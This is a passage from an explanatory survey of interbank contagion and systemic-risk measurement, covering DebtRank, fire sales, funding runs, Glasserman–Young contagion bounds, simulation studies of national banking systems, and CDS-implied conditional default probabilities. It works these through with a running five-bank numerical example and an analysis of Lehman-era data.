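Here hᵢ(t) is the share of its original equity that bank i has lost by round t, Aᵢⱼ is bank i's loan to bank j, and Eᵢ is bank i's original equity. The term in square brackets is what the borrower has lost since the previous round. A borrower drops out of the calculation once it has failed and its lenders have written off their loans.

Suppose the centre in the five-bank example loses 1, a tenth of its equity, so its h rises from 0 to 0.1. Each small bank has lent it 10 and has equity of 5, so the ratio Aᵢⱼ / Eᵢ is 2. One round of the rule gives:

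h = 0 + 2 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.2

Each small bank has lost 1, a fifth of its equity. The calculation stops there because nobody has lent to the small banks. The five banks together have lost 5 of their 30 in equity, whereas the clearing model gives a total loss of 1. If the centre loses 5, each small bank's h reaches 1 and all four are insolvent, even though the centre can still pay its debts of 140 from its assets of 145.

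That last result shows why DebtRank's estimates are high. A loan to a bank that has lost half its equity is usually worth more than half its face value, especially if it is due the next day. Bardoscia and colleagues also assume that lenders recover nothing from a bank that defaults. Glasserman and Young offer a compromise, in which a loan starts to lose value only when the borrower's assets fall below its debts plus a margin that the analyst has to choose.

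The original version handles circles of debt by letting a bank pass on distress only the first time it receives it. This stops losses from going round for ever, but it can leave out a much larger shock that arrives later. The later version by Bardoscia and colleagues lets banks keep passing on losses. Whether the losses die out then depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of ratios Aᵢⱼ / Eᵢ, which measures how strongly the network multiplies losses from round to round. If it is below 1, the losses shrink, and if it is above 1, at least one bank fails, however small the initial shock.

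In a ring of equal banks, this number is each bank's loan to its neighbour divided by its equity. If the four small banks have lent each other 2.5, the number is 0.5, and the first loss of 20 percent grows to 30 percent, then 35 percent, and settles at 40 percent. If they have lent each other 55, the number is 11, and a loss of 1 at the centre makes all four fail. In the clearing model, the same loss would not affect them.

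Bardoscia and colleagues applied their version to 183 listed European banks from 2008 to 2013. Because only the banks' totals were available, they reconstructed 100 networks for each year. They then reduced the value of every bank's outside assets by 0.5 percent. Contagion multiplied the direct losses by about six during the crisis and about three in normal times. Total losses were 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as with the original DebtRank. When they shocked one bank at a time, the banks that did the most damage also tended to be the most vulnerable to shocks elsewhere.

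Battiston and colleagues studied 22 institutions that each borrowed more than $5 billion on average from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes. Average DebtRank rose from 0.08 at the start of the crisis to 0.52 at its peak, when many institutions could each affect more than 70 percent of the network's value. DebtRank's correlation with an institution's size was always below 0.4. The researchers did not know what the institutions owed one another, so they used their shareholdings in one another at the end of 2007 instead. They measured capital by stock market value, so much of the rise probably reflects the fall in share prices, not a change in the links between institutions.

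### Forced sales

The clearing model leaves out the losses banks suffer when others sell the same assets. According to Glasserman and Young's survey, Cifuentes, Ferrucci and Shin (2005) add these losses. In their model, all banks hold an asset that is hard to sell quickly, and each bank must keep a minimum ratio of equity to assets. A bank that falls below the minimum sells some of the asset for cash, which lowers the price and pushes other banks below the minimum.

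Suppose the rule requires equity of at least 8 percent of all assets other than cash, and the small banks have no cash. Each has equity of 5 and assets of 60, a ratio of 8.3 percent. If the price of their outside assets falls by 2 percent, each loses 1, which reduces its equity to 4 and its assets to 59. It can then hold only 50 in assets other than cash, so it has to sell 9, almost a fifth of its outside assets. All four sell at the same time, which lowers the price again.

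If the price ends up 5 percent lower, each small bank loses half its equity before anyone has missed a payment. The small banks then fail if the centre pays less than three-quarters of its debts, which happens once it has lost more than 45.

The hardest thing to find out is how far sales lower prices, and Cifuentes and colleagues assume a formula for it. The analyst also needs to know what each bank holds. In *Asset-based Contagion Models for Systemic Risk*, Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2014) use a different network that links firms to the assets they hold, with a rule for how each firm adjusts its holdings when prices change. With low leverage, a shock spreads least if every firm holds the same diversified portfolio. With high leverage, it spreads least if firms hold separate assets, because every loss then forces large sales that would hurt any other firm holding the same assets.

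*Systemic stress test model for shared portfolio networks* applies the idea to the largest holders of Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government debt in 2010–2012. Its simulations closely match the order of events in the euro area crisis. But the researchers measured the model's parameters from the same crisis, so the match is not evidence that the model could have forecast it.

Forced sales and missed payments also interact. Amini, Filipović and Minca (2014), in *To Fully Net or Not to Net*, calculate both together and prove that exactly one combination of asset price and payments is consistent. They also study netting, in which banks cancel debts that offset each other. Full netting would remove the ring of 55. Partial netting leads to larger shortfalls and a lower asset price than full netting, and it can be worse than no netting. An analyst who ignores netting agreements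 can therefore overestimate or underestimate losses.

### Withdrawal of funding

A run on funding is calculated in the same way as a chain of defaults, but with every debt reversed. In the five-bank example, the centre has now borrowed 150 from depositors. It has lent 100 to households and firms and 10 to each small bank, and it holds 10 in cash. Each small bank has borrowed 50 from depositors and 10 from the centre, has lent out 55, and holds 5 in cash.

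If the centre's depositors withdraw 80, it uses its 10 in cash and calls in half of its 140 in loans. Each small bank must then return 5, which is all its cash. If the depositors withdraw more, the small banks must call in loans too. The threshold of 80 is the same as in the default version, but no bank has become insolvent, and the damage is the credit that households and firms lose.

In practice banks may withdraw more than they need. Gai, Haldane and Kapadia (2011), whose model Glasserman and Young also describe, include a multiplier for this hoarding. At its highest setting, a bank that runs out of cash calls in everything it has lent to other banks. A withdrawal of 11 would then make the centre call in all 40 from the small banks, and each would have to repay 10 with only 5 in cash. The small banks would run short after a withdrawal of just over 10, compared with more than 80 without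 hoarding.

Gai and colleagues simulated such runs on randomly generated networks. As they gave banks more lending partners, the probability of a widespread run first rose and then fell, but the share of banks affected by a run kept rising. They held each bank's total interbank borrowing fixed and made the banks alike, so the result may not apply to a market like Germany's, where a few large banks connect the rest.

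To run such a model on real banks, an analyst needs to know when each loan is due, how much cash each bank has, and what collateral its lenders demand. Balance sheets do not show how much cash a bank will hoard in a crisis, so the analyst has to assume an amount, much as Aarab and colleagues had to assume a cash threshold for distress.

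## Estimating the probability of a default cascade

The clearing model traces the effects of a loss that the analyst has chosen. In the five-bank example, the small banks default if the centre's outside assets lose more than 80 of their 150, but the model doesn't estimate how often that would happen. To get a probability, the analyst has to assume how likely losses of each size are, and how often several banks suffer them at the same time.

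### Drawing shocks and counting defaults

The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random shocks:

1. Choose a probability distribution for the loss on each bank's outside assets, and decide how closely the losses of different banks move together.
2. Draw a loss for every bank.
3. Clear the network to find out which banks default.
4. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which an event occurs is its estimated probability.

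The event is the default of all five banks. This network is small enough to calculate exactly the probabilities that a simulation would estimate. The table below uses two loss distributions that Glasserman and Young consider. Under the uniform distribution, a bank is equally likely to lose any share of its outside assets, which makes huge losses far too common. Under the second, the probability of losing more than a share y is (1 − y)²⁰, so the average loss is just under 5 percent. Glasserman and Young report that exponents of about 20 or more come closest to the loss distributions behind international capital rules.

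| Assumption | Uniform losses | Mostly small losses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the centre suffers a loss, which spreads through the links | 47% | 0.00002% |
| Each bank suffers its own independent loss, and the links are ignored | 61% | 0.0055% |
| Independent losses, with the links | 85% | 0.022% |
| All banks lose the same percentage, and the links are ignored | 90% | 12.2% |
| All banks lose the same percentage, with the links | 91% | 13.8% |

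In the right-hand column, the links make joint default four times as likely if losses are independent. Correlation has a much larger effect. If all banks lose the same percentage, joint default is more than 2,000 times as likely as with independent losses, even without links. The links then matter little, because every small bank fails even without them once losses pass 10 percent, and the links only lower that threshold to 9.4 percent. Real correlations lie between these extremes, so an analyst who badly misjudges the correlation can get a worse forecast than one who ignores the network.

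Estimating a probability by counting events in random draws also introduces sampling error. An event with a probability of 0.022 percent occurs about 22 times in 100,000 draws, and chance typically moves that count by about 5 in either direction. More draws reduce this error, but they can't correct a badly chosen distribution.

### A limit on contagion that needs no map

Glasserman and Young derived a limit on contagion from one bank to others that holds for any pattern of debts. Calculating it requires each bank's equity, the outside assets of the bank where the trouble starts, and the share of that bank's debts owed to other banks.

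Suppose that only this bank suffers a loss on its outside assets. Call the loss X, the bank's equity w, its outside assets c, and the share of its debts owed to other banks β. Every unit of the loss must finally fall on some bank's shareholders or on creditors outside the network:

1. The bank's own shareholders absorb w. The bank is then short of at least X − w.
2. Its outside creditors bear their share of that shortfall, which is at least (1 − β)(X − w).
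3. At most β(X − w) remains to use up the equity of other banks.

Contagion can therefore bring down a group of banks with combined equity W only if β(X − w) is at least W, which means:

X ≥ w + W / β

In the five-bank example, the centre owes 140, of which 40 is owed to the small banks, so β is 2/7. The small banks' combined equity is 20, so the smallest loss that could bring down all four is 10 + 20 / (2/7) = 80, the same threshold that the clearing model gives. In a less symmetrical network the true threshold may be higher, because losses at one bank can't use up the equity of another. The limit still holds if banks owe one another money in a ring, because shareholders or outside creditors still bear the loss in the end.

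The bank can't lose more than its outside assets. Contagion to the whole group is therefore impossible if W is greater than β(c − w). Writing λ for c / w, the leverage of the outside assets, turns this into what Glasserman and Young call the contagion index:

contagion index = w × β × (λ − 1)

For the centre it is 10 × 2/7 × 14 = 40. That is more than the small banks' combined equity of 20, so contagion is possible. If each small bank had equity of more than 10, the centre could lose everything without bringing down all four.

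The limit on X also limits the probability of contagion. With uniform losses, the centre loses more than 80 with probability 70/150, or about 0.47. The probability that independent direct losses make all five banks default is higher, at (14/15) × 0.9⁴, or about 0.61. Glasserman and Young call contagion weak when, as here, the banks are more likely to fail from independent losses of their own than from contagion.

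As a shortcut, contagion is weak if the average equity of the threatened banks, multiplied by the harmonic mean of their outside leverage, is at least as large as the contagion index. The harmonic mean is one divided by the average of 1/λ, where λ is a bank's outside leverage. The small banks pass this test because the product is 5 × 10 = 50 and the index is 40. The 2013 draft prints 20 and 16, which have the same ratio. If all banks have equal outside assets, they pass the test in any network. Contagion is therefore mainly a danger when a large bank can bring down much smaller ones.

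Weak contagion can still do damage, because the test compares contagion alone with direct losses alone, and in a crisis the two occur together. With independent uniform losses, the links raise the probability that all five banks default from 61 to 85 percent.

Glasserman and Young applied the method to the 50 largest banks in the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test. Outside assets averaged 24.9 times equity, banks owed an average of 14.9 percent of their debts to other banks, and β(λ − 1) averaged 3.2. A typical bank therefore could not bring down a group whose combined equity was more than 3.2 times its own. The data did not include each bank's debts to other banks, so Glasserman and Young assumed that these equalled its loans to them.

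The index can differ widely between banks of similar size. HSBC and Barclays each had assets of more than 1.7 trillion euros, and Barclays had twice HSBC's outside leverage. But HSBC owed an estimated 12.5 percent of its debts to other banks, compared with 3.2 percent for Barclays. This gives an index of about 186 billion euros for HSBC and 52 billion for Barclays.

Glasserman and Young then tested whether contagion from each of the five largest banks to various pairs of others was weak. It was, except when the pair came from near the bottom of the list. Contagion from BNP Paribas to Deutsche Bank and HSBC passed the test by a factor of more than 18, so a moderate error in the estimated debts would not change the result. Contagion from Deutsche Bank to the two smallest German banks in the sample failed it.

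The same data limit how much the links can add to average losses. No bank owed more than an estimated 43 percent of its debts to other banks. If no bank has more than a 1 percent chance of losing all its equity directly, the links add at most 0.01 / (1 − 0.43), or 1.75 percent, to the system's expected losses. This limit holds for any network and for correlated losses. It rises to 4.2 percent if each unit of shortfall destroys another 0.5 in bankruptcy costs. Average losses can be small even when the worst case is a disaster, so the limit offers little reassurance to a supervisor worried about rare collapses.

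These results also depend on extreme losses being rare. Suppose two banks each have a 1 percent chance of losing more than 10, which would make them fail. The first brings down the second only if it loses more than 20. If their losses are independent, the probability that both lose more than 10 is 0.01 percent. Under an exponential distribution, the first bank is exactly as likely to lose more than 20. But under a heavy-tailed distribution, in which doubling the size of a loss might only divide its probability by four, that loss has a probability of 0.25 percent, so contagion is 25 times as likely as two direct failures.

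Glasserman and Young prove that heavy tails can reverse their result in this way when losses are large enough. They also give an example in which heavy-tailed losses tend to hit several banks together, and direct failures are again the more likely cause.

### More links can make cascades rarer and wider

The limit applies to every network, but some networks come much closer to it than others. Upper (2011) explains in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* that Allen and Gale (2000) compared patterns of lending among four banks. They found that a system in which every bank lends to all the others is more stable than one in which the banks lend in a ring. A system split into separate groups is more prone to contagion than the fully connected one, but the separation stops contagion from reaching every bank.

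Suppose each of four banks has equity of 5, that all owe the same total to the others, and that a failed bank repays nothing. If one bank fails, the total number of failures, including the first, is:

| Each bank's debts to the others | Spread evenly over all three | Ring | Two separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

With debts of 12, even lending is safest, because each of the other three banks loses only 4. With debts of 18, even lending makes each of them lose 6 and fail, while lending in two pairs limits the damage to two banks. The best network for a small shock can therefore be among the worst for a large one. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, prove more generally that dense links make the system more stable when shocks are small enough, but beyond a certain size of shock they spread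 the losses and make it more fragile.

In *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2008, published in 2010), Gai and Kapadia separated the probability of a cascade from its size. They simulated 1,000 identical banks with random links. Each bank had assets of 100, of which 20 were loans to other banks, and equity of 4. For each average number of links, they generated 1,000 networks, wiped out the outside assets of one random bank in each, and counted the cases in which more than 5 percent of banks defaulted. They assumed that a failed bank repays nothing.

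The probability of a cascade rose with the number of links at first, because losses spread through links. It peaked at about 80 percent when banks had three or four borrowers on average, and then fell. When the average was above eight, cascades occurred in at most five of every 1,000 draws, but every bank failed in each one.

A bank with four borrowers has lent 5 to each, so a single default uses up its equity. A bank with eight borrowers has lent 2.5 to each and survives one default but not two. Cascades therefore rarely start in a well-connected network, but once one is under way, most banks soon have two failed borrowers and fail too. Gai and Kapadia think that real financial systems are probably in this range, since contagious crises are infrequent in developed countries. If so, a long record of surviving shocks is weak evidence that the system will survive the next one. Such a small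 probability is also hard to estimate by simulation, because only a few runs produce a cascade.

Gai and Kapadia expect that differences between banks would widen the range of networks in which cascades can occur, because some well-connected banks would still have too little equity to survive one default.

Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014) also distinguish between a bank having more counterparties and a bank depending more heavily on the ones it has. In their model, increasing either one can make cascades worse over some range and milder over another.

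Amini and Minca (2014), in *Inhomogeneous Financial Networks and Contagious Links*, offer a way to check a network of unequal banks without simulating every cascade. They call a link contagious if the lender would lose more than its equity when the borrower fails. Each small bank in the five-bank example has equity of 5 and has lent the centre 10, so the link is contagious if the centre repays less than half. Just after Lehman's failure, recovery rates were around eight cents on the dollar. Nobody knows when a bank fails how much it will repay, so Amini and Minca treat repayment as random, which gives each link a probability of being contagious.

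The analyst then adds up these probabilities for each bank's lenders. If the highest total, b, is below 1, each initial failure leads on average to at most 1 / (1 − b) failures along contagious links, counting the first. A bank with ten lenders, each with a 5 percent chance of a contagious link, has a total of 0.5. If that is the highest total, the limit is two failures. If the chance for each link doubles to 10 percent, the total reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives a limit. The calculation leaves out banks that fail from several smaller losses, and those failures turn Gai and Kapadia's rare cascades into total collapses. Amini and Minca give a separate condition for ruling out such collapses.

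### Simulations of real banking systems

Upper's survey covers more than 15 studies that simulated contagion with data on actual banking systems. Most of them made one bank fail at a time and assumed that its lenders lost a fixed share of what they had lent it. These studies therefore estimate the damage a particular bank's failure would cause, but not how likely that failure is.

Worst-case estimates vary widely between countries. In Germany, a single failure could destroy up to three-quarters of the banking system by assets if lenders' losses were high and nobody stepped in. Public guarantees and guarantees between banks limited the worst case to 15 percent. Netting also cut it from 76 percent to less than 10. A Dutch study found similarly catastrophic losses, but only if all the other European banks failed together as one bank. The failure of a Dutch bank destroyed at most 7 percent. The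 worst cases were 20 percent in Belgium and 16 percent in both Italy and the United Kingdom, while studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little contagion.

Furfine (2003) also found little contagion in the United States. He used payment records to reconstruct overnight loans in the federal funds market, where American banks lend one another their reserves. That market makes up only 10 to 20 percent of American interbank exposures, so his result leaves out most of the links through which losses could spread. He also simulated a loss of funding and found that if the market's largest lender could not lend, up to 50 institutions would be short by more than a tenth of what they had borrowed there that day. Upper considers this estimate too high because the data do not show whether the banks had cash or could borrow against securities instead.

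Funding also made a large difference in a Swiss study by Müller (2006), which simulated banks calling in all their loans to one another at once. Banks with just over half of the system's assets could not repay immediately, and the resulting defaults left almost 90 percent of the system, measured by assets, short of cash. Just under 5 percent became insolvent.

Toivanen (2009), in *Financial Interlinkages and Risk of Contagion in the Finnish Interbank Market*, estimated interbank loans with maximum entropy and found that five of ten Finnish deposit banks could have started a cascade in 2005–2007.

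Cont, Moussa and Santos used actual exposures between Brazilian institutions in 2007 and 2008. They measured an institution's importance by the capital that others can be expected to lose if it fails during a shock that also weakens them, and found that importance depends on the pattern and concentration of exposures as well as on size. Their measure is also called a contagion index, but it differs from Glasserman and Young's and requires the full network.

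To estimate the probability of contagion, the analyst also has to simulate what makes the first bank fail. Elsinger, Lehar and Summer (2006) did this for all Austrian banks in *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*. Their model draws losses on loans and market investments, identifies the banks that fail as a result, and then clears the interbank network to find which others fail. They estimated the network from each bank's total interbank lending and borrowing and from what was known about the structure of the Austrian market. The base case uses data for September 2002 and looks one quarter ahead.

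The researchers then varied their assumptions. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one bank failed through contagion.

| Assumption | Failed banks repay nothing | Failed banks repay all they can, with no bankruptcy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.863% | 0.045% |
| Loans and market investments do badly at the same time | 1.305% | 0.111% |
| Market losses build up over three months, not ten trading days | 3.179% | 0.622% |
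| Banks spread their interbank lending evenly | 2.020% | 0.920% |
| Banks net the debts that they owe each other | 0.825% | 0.085% |

If the risk stayed constant, the two base-case figures would correspond to annual probabilities of about 3.4 percent and 0.2 percent. They differ so much only because creditors recover different amounts. The assumed distribution of shocks also has a large effect, as the three-month variant shows. Spreading the lending evenly, as the maximum-entropy method does, raised the right-hand figure twentyfold.

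Contagion also became more likely in the simulation as direct losses brought down more banks. In the correlated variant, with failed banks repaying nothing, direct losses brought down at most five banks in 97 percent of scenarios, and contagion followed in about one in a thousand of those. It followed in about half of the scenarios where direct losses brought down 11 to 20 banks, and in all of those where they brought down more than 50. *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* concludes that correlation between banks' portfolios is the main source of systemic risk, and that contagion is rare but can wipe out a major part of the system.

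The same three researchers reached a similar view of ten major British banks in *Using Market Information for Banking System Risk Assessment* (2006), which estimates the correlation from market data. According to Upper, the study shows that analysts who ignore correlation and links considerably underestimate the probability of a systemic crisis.

Contagion looks more common in Sweden, where four large banks dominate. Frisell and colleagues (2007), also covered by Upper, found that the failure of one of the four leads to contagion in about half of cases if its lenders lose 40 percent of their loans. The study used the largest exposures that the banks reported. Upper suggests that Sweden may differ from Austria either because its banking system is concentrated or because the Austrian researchers used an estimated network.

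### What the simulations leave out

Most of this research suggests that chains of defaults are rare. But the models let losses spread only after a bank has defaulted, and the simulated banks do not react as trouble approaches. The previous section showed that, under other assumptions, a smaller loss at the centre would wipe out the small banks' equity. The table converts some of those loss thresholds into probabilities, using the distribution with mostly small losses and assuming that only the centre suffers the initial shock.

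| Assumption | Loss at the centre that is needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Basic clearing model | 80 | 0.00002% |
| Each unit of shortfall costs creditors another 0.5 | 56.7 | 0.008% |
| Forced sales have lowered the price of outside assets by 5 percent | 45 | 0.08% |
| Creditors recover half of a failed bank's assets | Just over 10 | 25% |
| DebtRank | 5 | 51% |

For the same five banks, the probability rises from about one in four million to one in two. The last figure is certainly too high, since DebtRank overstates write-downs, and the first is probably too low. In the second row, contagion is already more likely than independent direct failures, which have a probability of 0.0055 percent. Glasserman and Young find the same reversal with uniform losses, 0.62 against 0.61. They think falling confidence in a borrower matters considerably more than chains of default.

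Past bank failures don't show how likely a default cascade is. Upper knows of no bank that failed because of losses on its loans to other banks, although the collapse of the German bank Herstatt in 1974 arguably came close. This could mean that such failures hardly ever happen, or that governments have prevented them. Of 104 bank failures that Goodhart and Schoenmaker (1995) studied, almost three-quarters involved a bailout. Loans between banks are large enough that losses on them could cause a failure. At the end of 2006, the median bank's loans to other banks exceeded its equity in five of eight developed countries.

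After Lehman collapsed, no major institution failed because of direct losses on what Lehman owed it, though massive government support may have prevented such failures. Those losses did, however, set off the run on money market funds.

Depositors' fear of losses can do more damage than the losses themselves. Iyer and Peydró-Alcalde (2009) found that when a cooperative bank failed in India, banks with larger exposures to it suffered larger runs. A simulation that counted only losses would have missed these runs, although identifying the affected banks would have required the same exposure data.

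Studies that add further channels generally find more contagion. When Gai and Kapadia let the sale of failed banks' assets lower prices, cascades spread further and occurred in a wider range of networks. *How interbank lending amplifies overlapping portfolio contagion* (2013), a case study of the Austrian banking system, finds that interbank loans amplify contagion through assets that banks hold in common.

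Some common assumptions push up the probability estimated from the basic clearing model, so it can't be treated as a minimum. Upper's examples include ignoring netting, assuming that the authorities do nothing, and assuming that failed banks pay their depositors before they pay other banks. He thinks the simulations can show roughly whether contagion is a danger in a country and can identify the banks most likely to start it. In his own work on German data, some banks are among the likely sources however he specifies the model. He does not think the models are ready for stress tests, which deal with conditions in which banks react quickly.

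Upper is also not sure that adding more contagion channels would solve the problem, since it is probably impossible to know in advance which ones will matter. Before 2008, researchers had the tools to model a money market fund whose shares fall below a dollar, but he doubts that any of them would have thought to include one.

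## Estimating the probability that one bank fails given that another does

The simulations in the previous section need a map of who owes what to whom and an assumed distribution of losses. Analysts can also estimate failure probabilities from market prices. Investors trade insurance against the failure of large banks every day, and analysts can calculate the probability of failure implied by its price. Segoviano and Goodhart combined such prices to estimate how likely one bank is to be in distress if another is.

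### What the price of default insurance implies

A credit default swap (CDS) insures the holder of a bond against the borrower's default. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, which is a percentage of the amount insured. If the borrower defaults, the seller makes up the buyer's loss. If the premium just covers the expected payout, then:

s = P × (1 − R), so P = s / (1 − R)

Here s is the spread, P is the probability of default within a year, and R is the recovery rate, the share of the bond's face value that its holders get back after a default. If insuring a bank's bonds costs 1.2 percent a year and R is 40 percent, P is 0.012 / 0.6, or 2 percent. Most contracts run for five years, and analysts use a longer version of the same calculation for them.

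Nobody knows the recovery rate in advance. *Conditional and joint credit risk* (Lucas, Schwaab and Zhang, 2013) assumed 25 percent for euro area governments, at which the same spread would imply a probability of 1.6 percent. *Credit default swap spreads and systemic financial risk* (Giglio, 2016) reports that, before its bankruptcy, Lehman's spread peaked at about 7 percent a year. The paper's recovery rate of 30 percent implies an annual probability of about 10 percent. At the 8 percent recovery that creditors could expect just after the failure, the probability would have been 7.6 percent.

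The formula usually overstates how often defaults happen, because sellers charge more than the expected payout. Banks tend to fail when markets are in trouble and money is scarce, and sellers want extra for having to pay out then. Suppose a bank's true probability of default is 1 percent. The expected payout on 100 of insurance is then 0.6, but if sellers charge 1.2, the formula gives 2 percent. Economists call the formula's result a risk-neutral probability, and Lucas and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. Spreads can also be too high when few people are trading. Segoviano and Goodhart accept this but think the direction of a change in spreads is usually a good signal.

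Expected bailouts can push a bank's spread down, because investors who expect the government to rescue the bank will pay less to insure its bonds. Falasconi (2026), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, models American banks' spreads as depending on both default risk and expected bailouts, so a falling spread doesn't necessarily mean that a bank has become safer. Spreads on government debt can also include the risk that a country repays in a new currency. *Breakup and Default Risks in the Eurozone* (2022) separates this risk from the risk of nonpayment for France, Germany and Italy by comparing contracts with different definitions of default.

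### Why individual probabilities do not determine joint ones

Suppose again that banks A and B each have a 2 percent probability of distress. The probability that both are in distress could be anything from 0, if they are never in distress together, to 2 percent, if they always are, and the two CDS prices would be the same in every case.

Suppose the joint probability is 0.5 percent. In 1,000 equally likely scenarios for the coming year, the banks would then fare as follows:

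| | B in distress | B not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in distress | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| A not in distress | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Bank B is in distress in 5 of the 20 scenarios in which bank A is, so the probability that B is in distress given that A is comes to 25 percent, compared with 2 percent if the banks were independent.

With three or more banks, the joint default probability of each pair does not determine the probability that several banks default together. In an example from Giglio, three banks each have a 20 percent probability of default. The probability that both banks in a pair default is 7 percent for banks 1 and 2, 7 percent for banks 2 and 3, and 1 percent for banks 1 and 3. The probability that all three default can then range from 0 to 1 percent, and the probability that at least two default can range from 13 to 15 percent.

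### How Segoviano and Goodhart fill the gap

Segoviano and Goodhart start with an assumption about how banks' fortunes move together and correct it to fit the CDS prices:

1. Choose a starting density, which is a joint probability distribution for changes in the value of all the banks' assets. It is often a normal distribution. Each bank has a threshold, and a loss beyond it counts as distress, meaning large losses and possibly default.
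2. Work out each bank's probability of distress from its CDS spread.
3. Look for a new density in which each bank crosses its threshold with exactly that probability. Many densities meet this constraint, so choose the one closest to the starting density.
4. Read the joint and conditional probabilities from the result.

For two banks, the closest density is the p that minimises ∫∫ p ln(p/q) dx dy, where q is the starting density and x and y are the changes in the two banks' asset values. The solution is the starting density multiplied by a constant that depends only on which of the banks are in distress.

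Suppose the starting density gives A and B a 1 percent probability of distress each and a 0.156 percent probability of joint distress. CDS prices then put each bank's probability at 2 percent:

| Outcome | Starting density | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in distress | 0.156% | 3.21 | 0.5% |
| Only A in distress | 0.844% | 1.78 | 1.5% |
| Only B in distress | 0.844% | 1.78 | 1.5% |
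| Neither in distress | 98.156% | 0.983 | 96.5% |

Only the two 2 percent figures came from the market. The 0.5 percent also depends on the choice of starting density. As Radev (2012) points out in *Assessing Systemic Fragility*, if the starting density treats the banks as independent, the result does too.

The conditional probability has risen from 15.6 to 25 percent without any new information about the link between the banks. Segoviano and Goodhart regard this automatic increase as an advantage, because banks do depend on one another more in a crisis. But because the method produces the increase automatically, a rise in the conditional probability isn't separate evidence of greater dependence.

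Lucas and colleagues object that the density jumps at each threshold, and that beyond the thresholds it keeps whatever extreme dependence the starting density had. In practice, the shape of the starting density may matter little. Radev replaced the normal distribution with one that makes extreme losses more common and got almost identical results for euro area governments, while the assumed correlation mattered more.

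### The four measures

The table applies Segoviano and Goodhart's measures to banks A and B.

| Measure | Meaning | A and B | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint probability of distress | Probability that all banks are in distress | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Banking stability index | Expected number of banks in distress, if at least one is | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| Distress dependence matrix | Probability that one bank is in distress if another is, for every pair | 25% | 2% |
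| Probability of cascade effects | Probability that at least one other bank is in distress if a particular bank is | 25% | 2% |

To calculate the index, the analyst adds the two banks' individual probabilities of distress, 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, and divides the sum by the probability that at least one bank is in distress, 0.04 − 0.005 = 0.035. The result is about 1.14. With two banks, the index runs from 1 to 2, and a higher value means a less stable system, despite the index's name.

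The probability of cascade effects differs from the matrix only when there are more than two banks. If bank 2 in Giglio's example defaults, banks 1 and 3 each default with probability 0.07 / 0.2, or 35 percent. Adding these gives 70 percent, but this double-counts the cases in which both banks default. Correcting for that leaves a probability of cascade effects between 65 and 70 percent.

Segoviano and Goodhart found that the joint probability of failure moved by larger daily percentages than the average individual probability. This is weak evidence for their claim that dependence rises in a crisis, because it can also happen when banks are independent. If two independent banks' failure probabilities double from 1 to 2 percent, their joint probability quadruples from 0.01 to 0.04 percent.

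### Lehman and the other large institutions

Segoviano and Goodhart estimated the matrix for ten American financial institutions. The table shows the entries involving Lehman for 1 July 2007, before the crisis, and 12 September 2008, the last trading day before its bankruptcy.

| Other institution | In distress if Lehman is, July 2007 | In distress if Lehman is, September 2008 | Lehman in distress if the other is, July 2007 | Lehman in distress if the other is, September 2008 |
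|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual | 12% | 88% | 15% | 25% |
| AIG | 6% | 43% | 20% | 37% |
| Merrill Lynch | 31% | 37% | 35% | 59% |
| Wachovia | 10% | 27% | 26% | 43% |
| Morgan Stanley | 28% | 22% | 33% | 62% |
| Goldman Sachs | 31% | 18% | 43% | 75% |
| Citigroup | 8% | 13% | 22% | 47% |
| JPMorgan | 16% | 11% | 32% | 58% |
| Bank of America | 10% | 10% | 32% | 53% |

Given distress at Lehman, the average probability of distress at the other nine rose from 17 to 30 percent. Segoviano and Goodhart report 25 and 37 percent because their averages include Lehman's own 100 percent. Most of the increase came from Washington Mutual, AIG and Wachovia, while the figures for Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan fell. A conditional probability falls when the probability of the condition rises faster than the joint probability, and by September Lehman could easily have been in distress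 without a general collapse.

Washington Mutual's 88 percent probability of distress if Lehman was in distress was the lowest entry in its row. The probability was 97 percent if Bank of America was in distress, and at least 89 percent for every other institution in the row. Investors thought the savings bank was in serious trouble regardless of Lehman, so the 88 percent is not proof of a close tie between the two.

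The two entries for any pair share one joint probability, which makes it possible to compare the banks' individual probabilities. For Lehman and Washington Mutual:

0.88 × P(Lehman) = 0.25 × P(Washington Mutual)

Washington Mutual's own probability of distress was therefore about 3.5 times Lehman's. The gap between 88 and 25 percent reflects this difference and doesn't show which bank would have harmed the other. The same reasoning applies to American and European banks. A European bank's probability of distress averaged 7 percent if an American bank was in distress, while an American bank's averaged 32 percent if a European bank was. Segoviano and Goodhart suggest that a European failure would have been a sign of wider trouble, but the European banks were also less likely to be in distress.

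The probability of cascade effects for Lehman, meaning the probability that at least one other institution fails if Lehman does, reached 97 percent on 12 September. Segoviano and Goodhart consider this a signal of the possible domino effect that followed. But Washington Mutual's probability of failing if Lehman did was 88 percent, which alone put the measure at 88 percent or higher, so the measure gave little information about the other eight institutions. Radev found a similar problem with euro area banks, for which the measure quickly approached 100 percent and could then hardly rise further. He suggests also calculating the probability that at least two others default, or at least three.

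### Conditioning does not show causation

Segoviano and Goodhart warn that conditional probabilities "do not imply causation", but they also write that Lehman's bankruptcy appears to have sealed the fate of AIG and Washington Mutual. Two invented cases show why the warning matters, and both produce exactly the figures for banks A and B in the 1,000 scenarios above.

- **Common exposure:** The banks have no links, but both have lent against property. A property crash has an 8 percent probability. If it happens, each bank has a 25 percent chance of distress, independent of the other, and otherwise both are safe. Each bank's probability is 0.08 × 0.25 = 2 percent, and the joint probability is 0.08 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.5 percent.
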